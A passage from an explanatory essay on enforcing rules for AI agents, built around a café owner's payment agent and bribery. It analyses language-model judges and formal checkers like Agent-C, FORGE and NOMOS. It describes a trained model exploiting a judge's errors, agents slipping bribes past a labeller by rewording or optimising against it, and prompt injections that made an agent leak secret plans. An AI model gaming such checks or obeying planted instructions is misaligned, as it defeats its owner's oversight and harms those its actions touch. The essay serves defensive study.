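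The disagreement is less serious than the low κ suggests, because κ can't be high when one model outputs "yes" far more often than the other. The two models seem to rank the conditions similarly but use different thresholds for "yes". That is still a problem for an engineer, who has to choose a threshold.

An engineer might try to play safe by choosing the most cautious model, but which model is most cautious depends on the rules. On the regulatory conditions, GPT-4o almost never claimed that a fixed procedure could settle something that needed judgement. On 73 rules for a working credit agent, it did so for 71 per cent of the conditions that needed judgement, the highest share of the four. (That percentage rests on only 24 conditions, 20 of which the original rules marked as needing both a fixed check and a judge.)

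Rhodes suggests that rules for agents look more mechanical than they are because they often name database fields. One rule forbids the agent to mark a customer's consent as logged unless the customer has explicitly consented. The agent itself fills in the consent field, so a program that checked the field would be taking the agent's word, much as a hospital takes the physician's word when he labels his own message.

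Using several models helps if they make different mistakes. All four agreed that a fixed procedure could settle 33 of the regulatory conditions, and by the reference labels they were right about 32. However, they missed about four-fifths of such conditions. On the credit agent's rules, they agreed on 41 and were wrong about seven. A vote could not reveal those seven mistakes because all four models made them.

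More detailed instructions made the models agree more often, but not reliably on the right answer. Rhodes added a decision procedure and eight worked examples, after which the four models agreed on 71 regulatory conditions that they had previously disputed. Their agreed answers were correct for 57.7 per cent of these conditions, compared with 49.3 per cent for their earlier majority vote, but a program that always answered "a fixed procedure can settle this" would have scored 74.6 per cent. With eight different examples, also correct, the newly agreed answers were right 75.9 per cent of the time. So if the café owner gave a labelling model a few examples of bribes, its answers might depend a good deal on which examples she chose.

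These results need some caution, because a language model supplied the reference labels for the 231 regulatory conditions and Rhodes works at a company, Confidential Core AI. The model classed 78 of the conditions, about a third, as needing judgement. Agreement between models doesn't depend on the reference labels, and Rhodes found similar agreement, from 0.34 to 0.48, on 53 whole FINRA rules that a person had sorted. That person thought a fixed procedure could settle only 20 of them. Whole rules usually combine several conditions, so it isn't surprising that a larger share of them needs judgement.

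The models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, also date from 2024, and current ones may well do better. Rhodes later added a model trained to reason before it answers, and it answered even more often that a fixed procedure would be enough. But that model was small and open, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest systems.

Checking one judge against another doesn't solve the problem either. Rhodes compared automatically written checks for conditions from the EU AI Act with a reference judge's verdicts. The checks that matched the judge best on a first set of cases also matched it best on new ones, with agreement rising from about 30 to 77 per cent. Rhodes concludes that agreement with the judge is no evidence of whether a fixed procedure can settle the condition. That is somewhat too strong, since a procedure could settle 55.6 per cent of conditions in the group with the lowest agreement and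 79.1 per cent in the group with the highest, though the share did not rise steadily in between. The general worry is still reasonable, because a check that copies a judge also copies its mistakes. For example, two models may both find nothing wrong with the café's invoice because neither has a record of the phone call.

### Training against a judge

Labels become less reliable when a system can earn rewards from the labelling function's mistakes. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *PROBE*, where they trained a language model to play a customer and rewarded it for getting a flight-booking agent to break its rules. Fixed checks detected violations of 16 of the 20 rules, and a language-model judge helped to detect violations of the other four.

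One of those four requires the agent to get the customer's explicit confirmation before it changes anything, for example by making a booking. Under one training method, the number of violations of this rule that the judge flagged rose from 133 to 302. Mishra and colleagues later applied a fixed check to the same rule, and it confirmed none of the flagged violations. The customer model had apparently learned to produce conversations that the judge wrongly flagged. The number did not rise under a second training method, which uses the order of the scores but not their size.

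Two people labelled 208 examples from the four rules and agreed with each other almost perfectly, but the judge matched their labels on only 39.6 per cent. None of the missing confirmations it flagged in this sample was a real violation. Both labellers co-wrote the paper, which weakens this evidence, but their close agreement still suggests that most of the examples were not borderline and that a better judge might have done well. For confirmations, engineers could replace the judge with a fixed check, although it might miss violations that depend on wording, but nobody has a fixed check for bribes.

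In this experiment, training rewarded violations that the judge flagged, so it produced false alarms. An agent that learns behind a shield has the opposite incentive, because it earns its reward when a payment goes through. If bribes sometimes get good results and the labelling function misses certain kinds of bribe, training will favour them. Mishra and colleagues did not test this, but the mechanism would be the same.

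Even an agent that isn't learning can get a bribe past the labelling function by retrying. Suppose each new wording of the payment reference has an independent 10 per cent chance of getting through. An agent that tries up to ten wordings will succeed with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Real attempts are unlikely to be fully independent, but rewording can change a language model's answer. When Rhodes reworded conditions without changing their meaning, GPT-4o changed its answer on 44 per cent of those on which the models disagreed, compared with 7 per cent of the clear ones. The owner could reduce the risk by stopping the agent after its first blocked payment.

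### Specifications based on harm

Some researchers are more hopeful about defining such concepts formally. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes that AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees, in the form of a proof or a limit on the probability of failure. Such a guarantee requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which checks the system against both.

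"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that, given formal definitions of harm and causation, engineers could turn "never do anything that may plausibly cause a human to be harmed" into a precise specification. The paper acknowledges that neither concept is easy to define in general, but cites existing proposals. Joseph Halpern, one of its co-authors, has a definition of intent that also relies on causal models.

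The proposal allows much more expressive specifications than an ordinary shield does. They can include hyperproperties and questions about what would have happened otherwise, so they could state the earlier rule about threats to the coffee roaster. They can also be logical formulas in which neural networks supply the meaning of concepts that nobody can define by hand. One example is G ¬(pay ∧ bribe), with a language model setting *bribe*. Dalrymple and colleagues place this kind of specification in the middle of a scale that runs from no specification to a complete account of everything people want.

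The definition of harm in the paper's appendix shows what a specification would need. In simplified form, an action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than a default, and some other action would have led to a better outcome. The default is a number that comes with the model and depends on the context.

Suppose the city will allow only one new terrace on the café's street, and a rival café has applied too. For the rival, getting the permit is worth 0.8 and not getting it is worth 0.3. The owner's agent pays the consultant, and the rival loses a permit that it would otherwise have won. If the default is a fair decision, worth 0.8 to the rival, the payment harmed the rival. If the default is what applicants who don't pay usually get in this city, worth 0.3, the payment did no harm, because the rival is no worse off than the default. Somebody has to choose the default before the verifier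 can start, and this is the same choice between a moral and a predictive baseline that arose for coercion.

Even with the right default, a ban on harm would miss some bribes. If the owner would have won the permit on merit, the payment changes nothing for the rival, but it can still be a bribe. The engineer would therefore need a separate definition of bribery, based partly on what the payer and the official expect from each other. The world model would have to include those expectations and the local conventions about what counts as an offer.

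Dalrymple and colleagues also mention defining a concept by how a group of wise people would judge the outcome. The UK Bribery Act uses a similar test, based on what a reasonable person would expect. This states the ban neatly, but the world model would then have to predict how the group would judge a particular wedding gift, and a program that could do that reliably would already be an accurate labelling function.

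People are hard to model accurately, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model could allow for a set of possible behaviors and that the verifier could require safety under all of them. This is sound, but like the shield that tracked every possible hidden state, the verifier would reject every payment to the consultant.

Dalrymple and colleagues also show how a guarantee weakens when the world model may be wrong. If the chance of an error is at most ε at each step, a system that satisfies the specification in the model will satisfy it in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The same calculation works for labels. If the labelling function has a 1 per cent chance of missing a bribe at each payment, the guarantee for 100 payments is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Raising it to 99 per cent would require a chance of about 1 in 10,000 at each payment. The limit on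 errors must also hold at every step, whatever has happened before, and it may not if the agent searches for payments that the labelling function gets wrong. They warn that a measure which tracks harm well in normal situations can fail once a system optimises against it.

They mainly answer such objections by arguing that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal one at least states them where regulators and the public can challenge them. This is an advantage of labels. An auditor can see from a formula containing *bribe* exactly where a judgement enters and whose judgement it is, which is hard to find out when a single language model decides everything at once.

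They also point out that it can be easier to define safety for a whole system than for its parts. Engineers can define a collision, for example, without defining what it means for a car's vision system to recognise a pedestrian correctly. For bribery, the closest equivalent might be a rule that a licensing office's decisions must not depend on whether applicants have paid anyone. This rule is much like noninterference, and a city could look for violations by comparing many applications, but the café owner's shield has access only to her own.

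## What observable rules can enforce, and at what cost

An owner who can't state a ban on bribery exactly can still forbid something broader that a shield can check. Such a proxy rule covers observable facts and stands in for a prohibition it doesn't exactly match. Another example is the ban on referring patients to one's own practice, which Tschantz and colleagues suggested.

According to Schneider, a monitor that enforces one rule also enforces any rule that it implies, but may block conduct that the implied rule permits. The strictest proxy rules rely on this principle. In the extreme case, a rule that permits nothing implies every other rule on single records but is useless.

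The principle also helps with prohibitions that no monitor can enforce exactly. Schneider points out that monitors meant to stop information leaks instead enforce some stricter safety property, such as a ban on sending any message after reading a file. The café owner could treat coercion the same way. If her agent can send suppliers only an order form with a product and a quantity at the list price, it can't threaten them in writing, but it also can't ask for a discount or complain about stale beans.

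### A ban on gifts and a limit on gifts

Let *gift* hold when the agent makes a gift, *official* when the recipient is on the city's staff list, and *bribe* when the gift is a bribe. A ban on all gifts to officials is

G ¬(gift ∧ official)

As far as gifts are concerned, the rule the owner really wants is

G ¬(gift ∧ official ∧ bribe)

By enforcing a ban on all gifts to officials, a shield can guarantee that the agent never bribes an official with a gift, without having to determine whether any gift is a bribe. But the ban also blocks innocent gifts the owner may want to give, such as 500 dollars for the wedding of an old friend's daughter if the friend works in the licensing office.

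A limit of 50 dollars per gift does not prevent all bribes. A clerk abroad who wants 50 dollars to stamp a permit could receive it as a present. The limit also blocks some innocent gifts, such as a wedding present worth more than 50 dollars. Many people would still prefer it to a ban on all gifts, because it blocks fewer innocent gifts and the bribes it misses are small. A shield can also add up the gifts each official receives in a year, so that ten presents of 50 dollars count as 500.

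Neither rule covers a bribe that isn't a gift to an official. Both miss the payment to the consultant who shares her fee with her brother, because she is a private person who invoiced for it. Fifty glowing reviews of a shop owned by the officer's wife might also escape both rules if nobody had classified reviews as gifts.

Deciding whether a payment is a *gift* also takes some judgement, for example when the officer waits tables and the agent leaves him a tip. The owner can avoid that judgement by forbidding all payments to anyone on the staff list, which can be checked against a database. This stricter rule blocks the tip, the wedding present and the bookkeeping fee as well as the bribe, but it still covers only money that goes directly to the official.

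She could add rules for other routes. Schneider shows that several monitors working together enforce all their rules at once, so engineers can write and check each rule separately. But the agent can then do only what every rule permits, and each new rule may block more honest business.

### The least error of any rule over records

To compare proxy rules, it helps to know how well the best possible one could do. Group all cases by the record they leave. Let P(r) be the share of cases that leave record r, and let q(r) be the share of those cases that are prohibited. A rule has to give every case in a group the same verdict. If it allows them, it is wrong about a share q(r) of the group, and if it blocks them, it is wrong about 1 − q(r). The best rule chooses the smaller error in each group, so the least possible error is

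Σ P(r) × min(q(r), 1 − q(r))

where the sum is over all records. Choosing at random doesn't help. If the shield blocks a record with probability b, its error for that group is b(1 − q) + (1 − b)q, which always lies between the errors for allowing and blocking.

The least error is zero if there are no matched pairs, and if they are rare, a very good rule may still exist.

Suppose that 1,000 payments to consultants all leave the same record and that 20 of them are bribes. Allowing them all misses 20 bribes, and blocking them all stops 980 lawful payments. Allowing them all therefore gives the lowest possible error rate, 2 per cent, even though it lets every bribe through.

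Counting mistakes is misleading because the two kinds of mistake do different amounts of harm. Let M be the harm from missing a bribe and W the harm from wrongly blocking a payment. Allowing everything does 20M of harm, and blocking everything does 980W. Blocking everything does less harm only if M is more than 49 times W. An owner who would lose her business over one bribe might choose to block everything, but most owners who hire consultants probably wouldn't.

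A label can help even if it doesn't reduce the number of mistakes. Take the earlier labelling function, which flagged 18 of the 20 bribes and 49 of the 980 honest payments. It splits the single group into two:

| Group | Bribes | Honest payments | Blocking is cheaper if M/W is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| flagged | 18 | 49 | about 2.7 |
| not flagged | 2 | 931 | 465.5 |

Honest payments outnumber bribes among both flagged and unflagged payments, so the rule with the fewest mistakes still allows everything and makes 20 mistakes. But suppose a missed bribe is as bad as 10 wrongful blocks. Allowing everything is then equivalent to 200 wrongful blocks, blocking everything to 980, and blocking only the flagged payments to 49 + 2 × 10 = 69. Using the imperfect label reduces the harm by about two-thirds compared with allowing everything, although the shield still can't guarantee that it will block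 every bribe.

Like the earlier estimate based on Bayes' rule, such a calculation requires past payments that somebody has already sorted.

### Deposits just below the threshold

These calculations also assume that people won't change their behavior once they learn the rule, but they may. For example, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) describes a requirement that banks report any cash transaction above 10,000 dollars to the government. Congress wanted the reports because criminals were using banks to handle their money. A program can check the amount without any information about the customer's reasons, but the customer can avoid the report by staying below the threshold.

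In October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a casino in Reno, Nevada. A week later, he came back with $100,000 in cash. An official told him the casino would have to report a cash payment that large but could accept a cashier's check without a report. The casino lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to nearby banks. When he learned that banks also had to report large cash transactions, he bought several checks, each for less than $10,000 and each from a different bank.

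Each of these purchases was below the threshold. A rule that totaled a customer's purchases at one bank would also have missed them, because no bank's records contained more than one. A shared database could have totaled them across banks, but customers could then have spread their purchases over more weeks or sent friends to the bank.

Congress had already banned this tactic, which lawyers call structuring, in 1986. It did so because several appeals courts had not considered structuring a crime, which made it hard to prosecute people who laundered drug money this way, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, an archived manual entry for prosecutors. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* forbids people to structure transactions "for the purpose of evading" the reports.

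Congress thus added a rule about purpose to its rule about amounts. Suppose the café takes in 19,000 dollars in cash every week, and the owner deposits 9,500 on Tuesday and 9,500 on Friday. She might do this because her safe is small, or because she wants to avoid the reports. These two cases are a matched pair, because the bank's record is the same in both but the deposits are illegal only in the second.

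Ratzlaf admitted he had split the transactions to avoid the reports. A jury convicted him, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction five to four. A separate section punished only people who broke the law "willfully", and the majority held that this required proof that Ratzlaf knew structuring was illegal.

The majority also argued that structuring is not always sinister. It gave the examples of a business owner who brings 9,500 dollars to the bank twice a week to reduce the risk of a tax audit, a person who fears that the bank's reports will attract burglars, and one who wants to hide his wealth from a former spouse. It also cited a two-cent tax that applied from 1862 to checks for 20 dollars or more. A careful person could lawfully avoid it by paying a 20-dollar debt with two checks for ten.

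After the decision, prosecutors had to drop many cases because investigators had generally not collected evidence of what defendants knew about the law. Congress changed the statute that year. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, since 23 September 1994 prosecutors have had to prove only that a person's purpose was to evade the reports, not that the person acted willfully. The person who fears burglars now seems to be guilty, because he avoids the reports deliberately, but the café owner with the small safe is not. The U.S. Code sets a maximum of five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

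The agent's approval rule has the same weakness, because two transfers of 6,000 dollars avoid a threshold of 10,000. The owner can usefully add up transfers by payee and month. But a rule against splitting payments to avoid her approval would again depend on why the agent split them, since suppliers often ask for half the money in advance.

Adaptation can also change which proxy rule is best. In the example with the labelling function, blocking the flagged payments was worthwhile because 18 of them were bribes. If payers learn what triggers the label and only four flagged payments are still bribes, blocking the group stops 49 honest payments to prevent four bribes, which together count as much as 40 wrongful blocks. The owner would do better to drop the rule, even though the total number of bribes is the same as before.

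### Formal checkers for language-model agents

Recent rule checkers for language-model agents can enforce much more than limits on amounts. They usually check each tool call, a structured request such as "refund this order to this card", before it takes effect.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces developers' rules about the order of tool calls, their inputs and the contents of a database. One rule lets the agent look up an order only if it has already identified the customer and the order belongs to that customer. Agent-C translates the rules and the record so far into logical formulas, and a solver program determines whether the proposed call would break a rule. If so, Agent-C makes the model generate a different call.

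*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, which also tracks what may have influenced each action. For example, one rule blocks an email to an outsider if the agent has read both an untrusted document and a secret file that could have affected the email. The checker works even if the model has been completely fooled. In five trials, a language model with written instructions not to leak data received a document containing a demand for top-secret merger plans for a supposed compliance audit, and it sent the plans every time. With FORGE in place, none of the attacks succeeded.

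Writing such rules by hand takes time, so *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to extract them from an ordinary policy document. The extracted rules were often unusable. For example, the model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that also blocked the two tools for authenticating users, so no conversation could start. NOMOS automatically repairs or rejects faulty rules before it enforces any. Only 10 of 79 candidate rules for an airline remained, and 5 of 53 for a shop.

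Most of the tests used two kinds of benchmark. In τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench, a language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent must help the customer while following a written policy. AgentDojo hides malicious instructions in the emails, files and other material that an agent reads.

| Checker | Test | Measure | Without checker | With checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
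| Agent-C (Kamath and colleagues) | τ-bench, shop | runs that kept the rules | 93.0% | 100% |
| Agent-C | τ-bench, airline | runs that kept the rules | 70.0% | 100% |
| FORGE (Palumbo and colleagues) | τ²-bench, shop | tasks completed | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| FORGE | τ²-bench, airline | tasks completed | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| FORGE | AgentDojo | successful attacks | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| FORGE | AgentDojo | tasks completed without an attack | 83.7% | 62.5% |
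| NOMOS (Yu and colleagues) | τ²-bench, shop | changes that broke a rule | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| NOMOS | τ²-bench, airline | changes that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| NOMOS | AgentDojo, banking | successful attacks | 46.5% | 0% |
| NOMOS | AgentDojo, banking | tasks completed without an attack | 79.2% | 70.8% |

The checkers' results are not directly comparable, because the agents and measures differ. Agent-C's figures are for Claude Sonnet 4.5, FORGE's τ²-bench figures are averages over three large commercial models, and NOMOS's figures are for a much smaller open model.

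The gains in safety are large, and some have little downside. In 17 shop scenarios in which a customer wanted something forbidden, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the harmful action in 29.4 per cent of runs without Agent-C and in none with it. Agent-C also raised the share of shop tasks that the model completed within the rules from 76.5 to 80.5 per cent. That measure gives no credit for a task completed by breaking a rule, so a checker can improve it without helping the agent finish more tasks.

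In the AgentDojo results, stricter rules reduced the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. FORGE nearly eliminated the attacks, but the agent completed about a quarter fewer of these tasks. With a coarser information-flow policy, it completed only 33.2 per cent of them.

Yu and colleagues attribute part of the agent's loss of usefulness in the banking test to one rule that lets it pay only people whom the user has named or who already appear in the account's history. The rule stops the agent from sending money to an attacker whose account number comes from a planted instruction, but it also stops the agent from paying a genuine bill if the account number appears only in the bill. Apart from the number itself, the rule has little basis for distinguishing the two payments, because in both the account number comes from something the agent has read.

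The same rule also permits some payments the user doesn't want. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent diverted a payment to someone already in the account's history. A known-payee rule would also permit payments to the café's consultant after her first invoice.

Rules that fit any agent are easier to write but less accurate. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested five such rules on recorded AgentDojo runs of an older model, GPT-4o. Each rule requires an approval before one type of risky action, such as deleting or sending data, or making a payment. The rules flagged 70.1 per cent of the successful attacks, but also 29.3 per cent of the runs without an attack. In the banking tasks, those figures were 97.4 and 79.2 per cent.

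A rule that required approval before a payment flagged every payment because the AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals, not because of a fault in the logic. Kekatos and colleagues got better results with rules that used more of the record, for example by checking where a payee's name came from. However, an attacker can write to parts of the record, and one planted line defeated a simple version of this check in 94 to 99 per cent of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Requiring the name to come from the specific lookup that should supply it closed the loophole without flagging any more harmless runs. This problem of attackers adapting to a rule has a good solution because software can reliably record where a name came from.

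### What full conformance means

Agent-C's scores of 100 per cent measure conformance to the rules as written. Kamath and colleagues define a run as compliant if its record satisfies the formal specification, and prove that the record still satisfies it after every call Agent-C allows. The perfect scores confirm that the software works as the proof predicts, but they can't show whether the specification matches what the shop intended.

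The refund rule shows how a policy and its formula can differ. The shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The formula allows any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card". The shop's own software may well reject a nonexistent gift card, but the formula doesn't check that the card exists.

For tasks that need the customer's consent, Kamath and colleagues added a tool that only records the customer's confirmation. The agent calls this tool itself, so the rule guarantees that a confirmation entry comes before the change, but not that the customer agreed to it.

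Some of the airline rules in FORGE depend on why a passenger wants to cancel a booking. The checker takes the reason from what the passenger says in the conversation. This is a practical way to put purpose into a rule, but a passenger can satisfy the rule by lying convincingly. More generally, Palumbo and colleagues write that if a policy leaves out a condition, "runtime enforcement cannot recover the missing intent".

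Checkers score lower when the standard is independent of the rules they enforce. Yu and colleagues compared the agent's actions with a separate set of rules they had written by hand, which is why some violations remained. The results also depend on how the clause about customer confirmation is read. Without the checker, 66.3 per cent of the agent's changes to airline bookings broke a rule, but 36.8 per cent did under a more permissive reading of that clause.

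VIGIL (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compiles rules from the written instructions that come with an agent's tools. On 152 already labelled runs, it found 95.8 per cent of the violations, and 89.6 per cent of its alarms were correct. Li and colleagues add that it can't detect anything that never appears as a tool call. The untranscribed phone call between the café's agent and the consultant might be an example.

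*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) offers the most ambitious guarantee. It assumes the AI could output any action, and proves that the software around it carries out only permitted ones. The paper demonstrates this with PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. In the verified version, an agent can read files only within its workspace, use only approved tools, and take only a limited number of steps. Like a shield's guarantee, the proof holds for any AI, as long as the AI can affect the world only through the verified software.

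Moon and Varshney limit such proofs to rules about the type of an action, its arguments, the resulting event at the system's boundary, and the system's state. They exclude truthfulness, non-deception and non-manipulation, because checking these requires interpreting what the AI's output means. By the same criterion, a proof could cover "pay only consultants on the list" but not "do not pay a consultant in order to influence her brother".

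A proof can also succeed because the rule forbids nothing. Moon and Varshney used language models to write the formal specifications, starting from a template. When the template didn't fit the agent and the model could see the agent's code, the model left one of the template's fields empty. The safety condition about that field was then true in every possible run, and the specification passed all three quality checks and the final proof.

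### Where observable rules are enough

Observable rules are enough when the owner cares about the observable fact itself. If she wants her agent to spend no more than 5,000 dollars a month, she can tell from the amounts in the payment system whether it has obeyed. If two cases have the same amounts, either both break the limit or neither does, so the lowest possible error is zero. A list of approved payees works equally well if she wants money to go only to certain accounts, as does an approval requirement if she wants to see every large invoice before the agent pays it.

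These rules also limit the damage from wrongs they can't identify. A cap of 1,000 dollars a month on consultants' fees wouldn't stop the agent from passing a bribe through a consultant, but it would prevent a single payment of 4,000 dollars, as in the original example, and limit the total to 12,000 dollars a year. An approved list blocks payments to payees nobody has checked, but it doesn't prevent a bribe through a consultant on the list, and the owner has to keep the list up to date.

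The design of an agent's tools matters more than people might expect. Moon and Varshney point out that a narrow set of actions gives a strong guarantee, while a tool that can run any command makes the guarantee almost worthless. An agent that can only pay three suppliers at list prices needs few other rules. If it can also write emails, negotiate and hire people, it becomes much more useful to its owner, but the shield can no longer rule out bribery or coercion without blocking a lot of honest work.

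The shield can refer doubtful cases to a person instead of allowing or blocking them. Suppose each referral to the owner does a fraction k of the harm of a wrongful block, and she always decides correctly. A missed bribe again does as much harm as 10 wrongful blocks. Measured in wrongful blocks, the harm from blocking the 67 flagged payments is 49 and the harm from referring them is 67k, so referral is better if k is below about 0.73. For the 933 others, the harm from allowing them is 20 and the harm from referring them is 933k, so referral is better only if k is below about 0.02. If k is 0.2, the owner should review the flagged payments and let the rest through. The total harm is then about 33, compared with 69 if the shield blocks the flagged payments.

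The owner's review helps only if she can find out more than the shield checks, for instance by asking what the consultant did for the money or whether the consultant is related to anyone in the licensing office. In the original example, she approved the consultant's invoice and the bribe went through, because she saw the same heading and amount that the shield checked.

Asking the owner for approval too often also defeats the purpose of having an agent. Kekatos and colleagues consider their general rules suitable for selecting runs for human review, not for blocking actions automatically. But in the banking tasks, a person would have had to review about four out of five harmless runs. More specific rules, such as a cap for each supplier, would leave fewer payments to review, so the owner could focus on new payees and unusual fees.
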